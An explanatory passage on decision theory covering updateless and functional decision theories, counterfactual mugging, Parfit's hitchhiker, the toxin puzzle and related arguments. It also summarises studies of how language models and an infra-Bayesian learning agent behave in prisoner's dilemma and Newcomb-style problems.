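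MacAskill also objects that no sharp line separates a correlation from a prediction. Suppose that a physical process gives some people a tendency to take one box and also puts money in their opaque boxes. FDT recommends taking both boxes, just as it recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Now suppose that another agent observes the process, predicts the choice and puts the money in. FDT apparently recommends taking one box. In a series of intermediate cases, the observer understands less and less of what is going on. At some point in the series, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's recommendation.

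Yudkowsky and Soares's view that dependence can be weaker or stronger provides a partial answer. Suppose that the forecast follows the output of the agent's function with probability q, and that otherwise something unconnected with the function settles it. One-boxing is then better by

q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

The advice changes at q = 0.001, where the two options are worth the same, so their values don't jump. Any theory based on expected utility switches its advice at the point where two options are equally good. But FDT lacks a way to calculate q for an observer who only half understands the agent.

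### Newcomb's problem with realistic predictors

Neal, whose paper appeared in August 2026, also thinks that the right choice depends on the method of prediction, but he argues for this from CDT. To answer philosophers such as Arif Ahmed, who has called Newcomb's problem science fiction, Neal describes predictors who use statistical patterns and existing technology. They could measure a participant's height, head size or brain, and look up her age, course grades and place of birth. Such a predictor would be far from perfect, but accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices.

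Neal recommends taking both boxes in these cases. He supports this by comparing the problem with a simpler, impersonal version in which he hopes causal reasoning will seem more obviously right.

Neal's case for taking one box when the predictor is almost perfect relies on the participant being unable to tell whether she is the person or a conscious simulation. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely and would want the person to get the money even if she is the simulation. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and costs $1,000 if she is the person, an average gain of $499,500. If simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, Neal finds that choosing at random may be best.

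FDT gives advice similar to Neal's in the two main cases but doesn't require the simulation to be conscious. If an unconscious program could calculate what someone would choose, Neal's reason for taking one box would disappear, but the forecast would still depend on that person's decision function.

The two approaches also differ on problems with several people. Neal argues that, under the usual assumptions, people should defect in a prisoner's dilemma and not vote in a large election. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten agents who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten vote. If everyone knows that they all follow CDT, each agent votes only if they already expect the others to. If everyone knows that they all follow FDT, each agent treats the ten decisions as outputs of one function, and they all vote.

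### Language models told how similar they are

Programs are easier to copy than people, so AI systems may often deal with systems that decide in similar ways. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine language models respond to information about this similarity. In one experiment, each model played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after learning its similarity score with the other player. The scores ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers collected ten decisions for each setting.

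Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, and they began cooperating every time somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

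These results don't show whether the models' choices track subjunctive dependence. The scores in this experiment were just numbers in the prompt, not based on any measurement. Even a genuine score would measure how often two systems behave alike, which they can do without computing the same function. Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would choose the same act, as an agent following EDT would.

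Some responses may also have had little to do with the number itself. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. In a later experiment, Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating with a close enough copy, so an experiment to distinguish them would need a choice like XOR blackmail, where one theory recommends paying and the other refusing.

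## Calculating the best policy before the evidence comes in

Once an agent has worked out what depends on her decision function, she can use her prior probabilities to calculate which policy is best. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she uses her observations only at the end, to look up the act that the best policy assigns to them.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai describes the agent as a computer program that knows its own source code, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output Y. According to McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), the main calculation in Dai's solution doesn't depend on X. The program compares every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and chooses the best one. If it remembers that mapping, it never needs to calculate another expected utility.

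### From possible worlds to an act

The agent proceeds as follows:

1. List the possible worlds, which are the ways that things outside the influence of her policy might be, such as how a coin lands. Give each a prior probability.
2. List the observations she might make when she has to act.
3. Form every policy, by assigning an available act to each observation.
4. For each policy, work out the outcome in each world, including the responses of anyone who predicts or copies her.
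5. Calculate each policy's expected utility and find the policy with the highest.
6. Do whatever that policy assigns to the observation she has actually made.

In symbols, the expected utility of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(O(w, π))

where w runs over the possible worlds, P(w) is the prior probability of w, and O(w, π) is the outcome in w if the agent follows π. If π* is the best policy and she observes x, she does π*(x).

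The probabilities P(w) are the same for every policy, because anything that depends on the policy, such as the arrival of a demand in the blackmail case, belongs in the outcome. A commenter on *SUDT*, a LessWrong post that presents a simple model of this kind, asked what happens if someone tosses a coin only after the agent has acted in a certain way. The model can cover this case if each world specifies how the coin would land if tossed.

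The disagreements about dependence matter again in step 4. A follower of UDT supposes that her decision function has different outputs, so she needs counterlogicals. Some related theories use only causal links.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent loses nothing by choosing policies, because she can still adopt the policy of updating on each observation and then doing whatever looks best, if that policy is the best one. An agent who always updates can't adopt any other policy.

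The procedure is more a definition of the best policy than a practical method, because the number of policies grows so quickly with the number of signals. With 20 yes-or-no signals and two available acts, an agent would have to compare 2^1,048,576 policies. Soares and Fallenstein accept that nobody could run such an ideal procedure. They want one because they doubt that anyone can design good shortcuts without knowing what the shortcuts should approximate.

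### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known test of the procedure is *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* describes a version in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he pays her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails.

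| Policy | Heads | Tails | Prior expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | Gain $10,000 | Lose $100 | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value $4,950 higher than a policy of refusing. The coin then lands tails, and the predictor asks for the money. If the agent updates on this, she gives heads a probability of 0, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Agents who follow CDT or EDT update and refuse. An agent who follows UDT doesn't update, so she pays. The calculation can be correct without settling whether she is right to pay.

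The sum doesn't depend on a fair coin or a perfect predictor. Paying has the higher prior value as long as the probability of tails is below 100/101, or about 99%. With a fair coin and a predictor who is right with probability r, paying is better by

$5,000 × (2r − 1) − $50

which is positive whenever r exceeds 0.505.

The agent's payoff when the coin lands heads depends on what she would have done after tails, so the case is fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition only if "the problem at hand" includes the tails outcome. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, a problem is fair to an updateless agent if her payoff depends only on her behavior, including how she would respond to inputs she never receives. For a problem to be fair to an agent who updates, her payoff must depend only on how she responds to the inputs she does receive.

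Scott Garrabrant prefers a card game to Nesov's case, which can look like a trick because a stranger arranges everything. In the card game, the player creates the same conflict for herself. Player A receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it. Player B can predict A's policy perfectly, but he sees the card only if she shows it. He then states his honest probability, p, that the card is high, and A loses p² dollars.

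| Policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show only a low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show only a high card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Always show | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

A player holding a low card can cut her loss from 25 cents to nothing by showing it. But if her policy is to show low cards, B knows that a hidden card must be high, so she loses a dollar whenever she has a high one. The best policy is to keep every card hidden, including the low ones.

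In another variant, the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if he predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who always pays ends up with $9,900 either way, while one who always refuses gets nothing. Updating therefore loses money however the coin lands, whereas in the original mugging an agent who sees tails does better by refusing.

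All these sums assume that the agent values money equally in every possible world. A commenter on *SUDT* objected that someone who cares only about the world she turns out to live in would refuse to pay the mugger, even if she follows the updateless procedure. The reply was that a decision theory takes an agent's values as given. Another commenter pointed out a difficulty with selfish values. If someone copies an agent who follows UDT, both copies will care equally about the first copy, whereas two copies of a typical selfish person would each care more about themselves.

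### Choosing for several people at once

*SUDT* applies the procedure to a case in which a million people sit in separate rooms, all reasoning in the same way and wanting the same thing. A predictor tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, he asks all of them to name a side, and if it lands tails, he asks one person chosen at random. The world survives only if everyone he asks names the side the coin landed on.

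If they all follow the policy of naming tails, the world survives with a probability of 99.9%. If they all follow the policy of naming heads, it survives with a probability of 0.1%. But a person who updates on having been asked will be almost certain that the coin landed heads:

- Heads, and he asks her: 0.001 × 1 = 0.001
- Tails, and he asks her: 0.999 × 0.000001 = 0.000000999

Heads is now about 1,001 times as likely as tails. If she assumes that the others will choose as she does, she concludes that naming heads is nearly certain to save the world. Everyone who follows this reasoning names heads, and the world almost certainly ends.

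Her updated probabilities correctly describe what probably happened, but she goes wrong when she combines them with the assumption that her answer determines everyone's. If the coin landed heads, a million people make the same calculation, and each counts the entire result as the effect of her own answer. A commenter suggested, about a similar case with copies, that an agent who updates should count herself only partly responsible. If she counts herself responsible for one-millionth of the result after heads, the weights become 999 to 1 in favor of tails, and she gives the right answer. An agent can therefore update and still avoid disaster in this case, but only by adding a rule about responsibility that the updateless calculation doesn't need.

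### Why the agent must compare whole policies

Dai's original theory, now called UDT 1.0, was updateless but still chose one act at a time. The program looked for the best output for the input it actually received, judged by its prior probabilities. Dai later found a case in which this method fails.

Someone copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

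The copy that sees "1" asks which output would be best for that input. The answer depends on the output for "2", which it hasn't settled. A and B therefore look equally good, and the copy breaks the tie with a fixed rule, such as choosing whichever letter comes first in the alphabet. The other copy reasons the same way about "2" and uses the same rule, so they both choose A and get nothing.

In UDT 1.1, the program compares complete mappings instead:

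| Output for "1" | Output for "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

The second and third rows still tie, but a fixed rule for breaking the tie is now harmless. Both copies run the same program, so they pick the same row. If they pick the second, the copy that sees "1" chooses A and the copy that sees "2" chooses B. McAllister gives this version of the theory and cites the post in which Dai described it as fixing a bug.

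### What a deterministic policy can cost

A policy assigns one act to each observation, so an agent who makes the same observation in two different situations must act the same way in both. In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the example of an absent-minded driver whose route has two identical intersections. When he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Turning off at the first is worth 0 to him, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

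He has only two deterministic policies. Turning off yields 0, and continuing yields 1. To get 4, he would have to do different things at two places that look the same to him. Suppose instead that he continues with probability c at each intersection. The expected payoff is

(1 − c) × 0 + c(1 − c) × 4 + c² × 1 = 4c − 3c²

This is highest when c = 2/3, where it is 4/3. A driver who can't randomize therefore loses 1/3.

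He can recover this loss without giving up determinism. Suppose he rolls a die at each intersection. The number is then part of what he observes, and a deterministic policy of continuing on 1 to 4 and turning off on 5 or 6 is worth 4/3. The driver only needs an input that can differ between the intersections in a way he can't foresee. A program's random-number generator wouldn't help if it started from the same state each time, because it would produce the same number at both intersections.

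The case also shows how an agent can go wrong by recalculating halfway. A driver with the 2/3 policy always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so when he finds himself at an intersection, there is a 3/5 chance that it is the first. Suppose he keeps that figure fixed and chooses a new c for the rest of the trip. He maximizes

3/5 × (4c − 3c²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3c)

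and gets c = 1/3. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at both intersections averages only 1. His mistake was to let c vary at both intersections while holding fixed the 3/5, which depends on c. If he varies only his present act and assumes he will use the 2/3 policy at the other intersection, continuing and turning off are both worth 1.6, and he has no reason to abandon his plan.

### Other theories that evaluate policies

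Barnett proposes *policy-based causal decision theory* (PCDT) as a way to get most of UDT's results without counterlogicals. The agent draws an ordinary causal graph and adds a node for her policy, meaning the physical thing that implements her decision procedure, such as source code or a collection of neurons. This node has causal effects on her act and on any forecast that someone bases on it. The value of an act a in a decision problem D is

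EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(policy = "do a in D")) × U(o)

where o runs over the outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's policy causes the prediction, so she takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, it doesn't cause the lesion, so she smokes.

PCDT and functional decision theory (FDT) can differ on how an agent should play against a twin. Barnett imagines a professor who writes a decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students who each build an agent that runs it. The whiteboard algorithm is a common cause of what both agents do, so under PCDT each should cooperate. In a second version, the professor only asks the students to implement their favorite decision theory, and they happen to write the same algorithm. Each agent's policy now comes from its own designer and has no effect on the other agent, so neither has a causal reason to cooperate. Under FDT, they should cooperate in both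 versions because they compute the same function.

Barnett also has to say how much a policy covers. Suppose a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to someone, and people who registered their interest last year get $100 off. She can't remember whether she registered and thinks that the probability is p. Joining is worth

p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $100p − $50

so she should join only if p is more than 0.5. The best overall plan was to register and then join, and an agent who simply acted out that plan would join even if she had almost certainly not registered. Barnett avoids this by treating policies as different only if they disagree about the decision she faces now. If she is really unsure what she did last year, Barnett argues, that earlier act isn't something her present choice of policy controls. This gives the right answer, but it means that someone has to decide what a policy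 includes before the calculation can start.

Barnett compares PCDT with two earlier theories:

- Wolfgang Spohn draws a graph in which the agent's decision is a common cause of her act and the prediction. He then simplifies the graph by removing the decision and drawing an arrow from the act to the prediction. The arrow looks like backward causation, but it only summarizes the effect of the common cause. Spohn concludes that taking one box is rational on causal grounds. Barnett suspects that his theory is equivalent to PCDT.
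- Christopher Meacham's *cohesive* theory, which starts from the agent's probabilities before she had any evidence, has her choose a strategy for every decision problem she could ever face. If she isn't sure what those probabilities are, she averages over the candidates. Meacham leaves open whether strategies should count as causes of outcomes or as evidence for them.

Barnett objects that Meacham's agent discards too much of her knowledge. To see why she should take one box, she needs to imagine choosing before the prediction is made, but she doesn't need to forget everything she knows.

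Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, find two ways to extend evidential decision theory (EDT) to agents who act and observe repeatedly. An *action-evidential* agent treats only her next act as evidence, while a *policy-evidential* agent treats everything she would do for the rest of her life as evidence. Causal decision theory (CDT) has only one extension, because later acts don't affect earlier events, and so adding interventions on them doesn't change what an agent should expect to observe next.

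The two evidential theories disagree about an agent who may have a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. She starts with a 50% chance of being infected. Infection reduces her utility by 10, and seeing a doctor, who can test for the parasite and remove it, reduces it by 4. If she doesn't see the doctor, she may later meet a kitten. Without the doctor, her expected loss is 10 times her probability of being infected, so the visit is worthwhile if that probability is above 40%. The action-evidential agent still puts it at 50%, so she goes. The policy-evidential agent knows that she wouldn't pet a kitten if she met one, and she counts this as evidence that she is healthy. Her probability of infection falls below 40%, so she stays at home. She becomes more optimistic by considering a meeting that may never happen, which doesn't change whether she is infected.

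Policy-evidential agents choose policies but still update on what they have already seen. In a version of Newcomb's problem where an agent may look into the opaque box first, both kinds of evidential agent avoid looking because they know they would take both boxes once they saw what was inside. An updateless agent could look and still take one box. The causal agent takes both boxes whether or not she looks. In another version, the causal agent will pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes, provided she can sign it before the prediction. She then takes one box and gets the million, while the evidential agents take one box without paying for the contract.

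| Theory | What the agent varies | What she assumes she knows |
|---|---|---|
| UDT | Her function's outputs for all inputs | Only her prior |
| PCDT | Her physical policy for the present decision | Nothing observed since the policy came to exist |
| Meacham's cohesive theory | Her strategy for every decision problem | No evidence at all |
| Spohn's theory | The decision behind her act and the forecast | Unclear, on Barnett's reading |
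| Action-evidential | Her next act, as evidence | Everything observed so far |
| Policy-evidential | All her remaining acts, as evidence | Everything observed so far |
| Sequential CDT | Her next act, as a cause | Everything observed so far |

Sequential CDT and PCDT both use causal links, but they place the agent's choice at different times. Everitt and colleagues intervene on acts that come after the forecast, while Barnett intervenes on a policy that comes before it.

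### An experiment with a learning agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that chooses policies, and tests it on Newcomb's problem. The program uses *infra-Bayesianism*, a framework for agents that can't assign a definite probability to everything. Where such an agent has no grounds for a probability, it considers a set of possible models and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value across them.

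In the experiment, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1, reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

(2α − 1)p + (1 − α)

A perfect predictor forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it, and a predictor with accuracy 0.5 guesses at random. The average reward comes to

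11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p

so it rises with p when α is above 0.55 and falls with p when α is below 0.55.

| Predictor's accuracy | Always one-box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

The results are averages over 1,000 episodes. The agent switched from taking two boxes to taking one at a forecast accuracy of 0.55, as it should, and earned the highest possible average reward throughout. Mixing the two acts never helps here because the forecast changes in step with p.

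The result confirms that a program can carry out the calculation, but it isn't evidence that a program can learn to take one box. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Because there was no uncertainty about which model is right, its worst-case rule made no difference, and an agent that maximized expected value over the same policies would have behaved identically. The researchers claim that their agent outperforms classical decision theories on this problem, but they only discuss what CDT and EDT would recommend, without running agents that follow them. They also acknowledge that EDT leads to one-boxing.

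### How the choice of prior can go wrong

An agent can calculate perfectly and still adopt a bad policy if she starts from the wrong prior. Barnett considers a swindler who tosses a coin until it lands tails and then asks for money as if he had tossed it once. If he asks for $5, paying him is worth −$5, since he was never going to give anyone a prize. An agent who models his game correctly refuses, but one who believes him pays every time.

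Her prior also needs to cover predictors she hasn't met. Suppose she thinks an honest mugger of the kind Nesov describes is as likely as a predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay such a mugger. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 if the mugger exists, and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 if the other predictor exists, so she should refuse. Meeting the mugger doesn't change this, because she ignores that observation when she compares policies.

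An agent who reconstructs her prior from an earlier point in her life ignores more evidence but benefits from more predictions of her behavior. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem of not going back far enough with a follower of causal decision theory, who wants to precommit before a prediction, as in Newcomb's problem, but sees no reason to afterwards. If she can reprogram herself, she will therefore become an agent who judges policies from the moment of the change, which helps only with predictions that haven't yet begun.

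Soares and Fallenstein test this with a case called *retro blackmail*. The researcher obtains the trading program's original source code. The program then gets a chance to modify itself so that it will never pay, before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. They argue that a causal agent won't make the change, even if it chooses policies, because it treats what the researcher's copy of the program would do as independent of its own choice. If it is sure that the copy would decline the modification, it expects blackmail whatever it does, and being unable to pay would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. It would even spend $49 million to avoid the modification.

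Barnett disagrees, arguing that the program should make the change. Under PCDT, the policy node represents the original source code, which causes both the program's choice and the researcher's forecast. The two sides differ over whether a program that is already running may treat its original code as varying with its decision.

Barnett says the policy begins with the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's decision procedure. In a deterministic world, the initial state of the universe already settles what the policy will be, but the early universe doesn't implement the procedure, and neither does the programmer who will write the code. This rule is fairly clear for software but much less clear for people, whose ways of deciding develop over many years. Barnett admits that even in the smoking lesion problem, the line between what influences a policy and what belongs to it looks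 worryingly arbitrary.

Joe Carlsmith raises a similar doubt in his essay *Can You Control the Past?* (2021). He is drawn to acting on policies that one would have chosen in advance, but is unsure which earlier state of knowledge an agent should choose them from.

**Uncertainty about mathematics.** In *logical counterfactual mugging*, the predictor uses the 10,000th digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, he asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, he gives her $10,000, provided she would have paid had it been even. An agent who doesn't know the digit might give each possibility a probability of 1/2, which makes a policy of paying worth $4,950 on average. But the digit is fixed, so if it is even, an agent who could calculate it at the start would give "even" a probability of 1 and refuse to pay. The best policy therefore depends on how much mathematics we assume the agent has done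 before choosing it.

She can't avoid the problem by ignoring all mathematics, because she needs arithmetic to calculate expected utilities. But if she uses everything she can prove, she may prove what the digit is. A proposal reported on LessWrong is to use *logical inductors*, procedures that assign probabilities to mathematical claims and improve them as they calculate more. She would still have to decide which stage of the procedure supplies her prior.

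An updateless agent can respond to evidence, as in the choice between avocado and hummus, but she can't use it to revise the probabilities she judges policies by. If her prior ignored a possibility or made it far too unlikely, no later observation will make her weigh it properly.

One compromise is to update on some evidence and ignore the rest. An agent who follows PCDT keeps what her model contained before her policy existed and ignores what she has observed since. A causal agent who modifies herself at noon does the same, with noon as the cutoff. A later cutoff lets the agent learn more before she commits, but leaves her vulnerable to anyone who predicted her behavior before it.

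Infra-Bayesian agents use a different compromise. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent updates on it but carries forward the value that her policy would have earned in those histories. In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, an agent who sees tails still counts 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 from the heads branch toward the policy of paying. Adding 0.5 × (−$100) for the branch she is in gives $4,950 again, so she ranks the two policies as she did before the toss. She can still use what she sees to learn about questions to which she has assigned ordinary probabilities.

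Aryal and colleagues tested how such an agent handles a bad prior. It repeatedly chose between two slot machines, one paying $1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In some runs, the better machine was also a trap that occasionally cost $1,000. A standard agent started with a prior probability that the run contained a trap and always chose the machine with the higher expected value. The infra-Bayesian agent had no such prior and guarded against the worst case.

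| Runs with a trap | Standard agent's prior for a trap | Standard agent's median regret | Infra-Bayesian agent's median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

Regret here measures how far an agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knows which kind of run it is. With the badly wrong prior, the standard agent suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. But when traps were rare and the standard agent's prior was accurate, the infra-Bayesian agent had about a hundred times as much regret as the standard agent because of its caution.

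## Whether to follow the policy when it does worse in the case at hand

An agent can calculate the best policy correctly and then face a situation in which she knows that another available act would leave her better off than the one the policy requires. Should she follow the policy anyway? Assume that no contract or drug forces her to, and that she will never face a similar choice again, so following it can't earn her a useful reputation.

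Three claims about such a case are easy to confuse:

- It was rational for her to adopt the policy.
- It is rational for her to be disposed to follow it.
- It is rational for her to do what it requires now.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) can accept that the policy and the disposition are rational but deny that the act is, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who thinks the act is rational has to explain why a rational policy or disposition makes it so.

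### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Barnett quotes, a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He promises the only other driver a reward for rescuing him, which he will pay at home. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the story definite stakes. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. If the driver judges honest promises equally well, the two policies compare as follows:

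| What she would do in the city | Driver judges her correctly (99%) | Driver misjudges her (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Rescued, loses $1,000 | Left to die, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Left to die, loses $1,000,000 | Rescued, loses nothing | $990,000 |

Paying is the better policy by $979,010, and it remains better as long as the driver predicts slightly more accurately than a coin toss. Once the agent is in the city, however, paying just costs her $1,000. Under CDT she refuses, because paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. Under evidential decision theory (EDT) she also refuses, because she already knows that she is safe, and paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. If she foresees this in the desert, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her there.

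Many people feel that the hitchhiker should pay, but they may be responding to a moral reason, since she made a promise and the driver saved her life. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is part of why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. They consider the two cases equivalent. The driver rescues the agent if she predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 once safe, and the predictor supplies $1 million if she predicts that the agent will leave $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. To tell whether paying is rational, as opposed to decent, we have to imagine a hitchhiker who cares only about her own survival and her money.

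Yudkowsky and Soares think she should still pay. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. They also expect a correct decision theory to recommend its own use, whereas a follower of CDT who could redesign herself would stop using it for future problems of this kind. They add that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem, although economists usually hold that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off.

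Some defenders of CDT accept that an agent may rationally make a plan and later depart from it. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce as examples. These philosophers think the rescued hitchhiker and the dying one face different choices, so different acts are best.

### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published a purer version of the problem in 1983. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention at midnight, and if she has it, the money will be in her account the next morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money. The rules forbid tricks such as hypnosis or hiring someone to punish her if she doesn't drink.

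Suppose that the day of illness is as bad for her as losing $5,000.

| | Drinks the toxin | Doesn't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to at midnight | Gains $995,000 | Gains $1,000,000 |
| Didn't intend to | Loses $5,000 | Gains nothing |

By the afternoon, drinking would cost her $5,000 whether or not she has the million. Kavka concluded that someone who understands this can't form the intention to drink, however much she wants the prize. People can't simply decide to intend something they see no reason to do, and she sees that she will have no reason to drink.

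The puzzle differs from Parfit's because the billionaire rewards a state of mind rather than a forecast of an act. Someone could sincerely intend to drink, change her mind the next morning and keep the whole million, but she couldn't have planned to do so, because then she wouldn't have had the intention. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) would therefore ask how closely her intention at midnight depends on what she decides in the afternoon. With these figures, drinking is the better policy if it raises the probability of passing the scan by more than half a percentage point.

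The case is awkward for the view that the agent should adopt the policy but that acting on it would be irrational. If she thinks the act would be irrational, she can't adopt the policy without deceiving or changing herself. An agent who thinks that drinking is rational doesn't have this difficulty.

### Constrained maximization and resolute choice

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that following the policy can be rational even when it does worse in the case at hand. A *straightforward maximizer* does whatever is best for her on each occasion. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, even when she could gain by cheating them, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximizer. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often, but not always, tell which kind of person they are dealing with.

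Suppose that cheating a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3 and being cheated 0. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population, p the probability that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the probability that one of them mistakenly cooperates with a straightforward maximizer. The expected payoffs are then

Constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

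Straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximizers do better when their chance of recognizing each other is more than three times their chance of being fooled by a cheat. For example, if they recognize each other 60% of the time, they do better as long as cheats fool them less than 20% of the time. When this condition holds, the constrained disposition is rational. Gauthier concluded that the acts it leads to are also rational.

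The sum supports only the claim about the disposition. A constrained maximizer whose partner can be cheated would get 1 by cheating and 2/3 by cooperating, and a critic can agree that her disposition is useful while denying that cooperating is rational now. Gauthier later defended the step from the disposition to the act with a more restrictive test. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if she can expect to do better by continuing with it than if she had never adopted it.

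| Case | Without the plan | Carrying out the plan now | Carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker in the city | Probably dead in the desert | Alive, loses $1,000 | Yes |
| Toxin, with the million paid | No million | A million and a day's illness | Yes |
| Trading program, with the virus out | Pays, loses $100 million | Refuses, loses $150 million | No |

This test explains why paying the driver seems more reasonable than accepting a disaster for the sake of a policy. The hitchhiker has already received what she is paying for. But the test doesn't help the trading program in the blackmail case. The researcher forecasts what the program will do once the virus is out. A program that applied Gauthier's test would give in at that point, so the researcher would release the virus. An agent who relies on the test can therefore benefit from making sincere promises but not from being predictably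 willing to refuse a threat at a loss.

In his account of *resolute choice*, Edward McClennen distinguished several ways of handling a plan that one will later be tempted to abandon. A *myopic* chooser adopts the plan without foreseeing the temptation, and then gives in. A *sophisticated* chooser foresees that she would give in, so she rejects the plan and looks for the best one she will actually follow. In the desert, she might spend thousands of dollars on a device that would force her to pay. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and follows it because she has adopted it, so she doesn't need the device.

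McClennen argued that resolute choosers do better by their own standards. Both the traveler in the desert and the same person later in the city prefer paying $1,000 for a rescue to not being rescued. This is a good reason to want to be resolute. In the city, though, she has already been rescued, and a follower of CDT will point out that she now does better by not paying. McClennen has to say that she isn't entitled to judge her options by her present situation alone, as if she had never made the plan. Updateless decision theory (UDT) requires something similar, but it applies even if the agent never actually made a plan.

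### Making oneself irrational

Parfit concluded instead from such cases that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In another of his examples that Barnett discusses, an armed robber tells a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one if he refuses. If the man gives him the gold, the robber will probably kill the family anyway, so that nobody can report his car's number. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time, then begs the robber to go on torturing him. Threats no longer work, so the robber can only flee. Parfit thought that taking the drug was rational, but that the man's behavior afterwards was not.

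Barnett replies that the later behavior is rational too, since it is part of the plan with the best results. The man needs the drug only because the robber can't predict what he would do without it. Barnett's reply seems to stretch the word "rational" too far. When the man takes the drug, he accepts a risk that he will hurt his children while under its influence. The risk may be worth taking, but if he does hurt them, few people would call that rational.

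The case shows that an act doesn't become rational just because it was rational to cause the state that produces it. But it is weaker evidence about the hitchhiker, because she would pay after judging that she should, whereas the drug stops the man from using his judgement. Gauthier and McClennen could accept everything Parfit wrote about the drug and still defend paying the driver.

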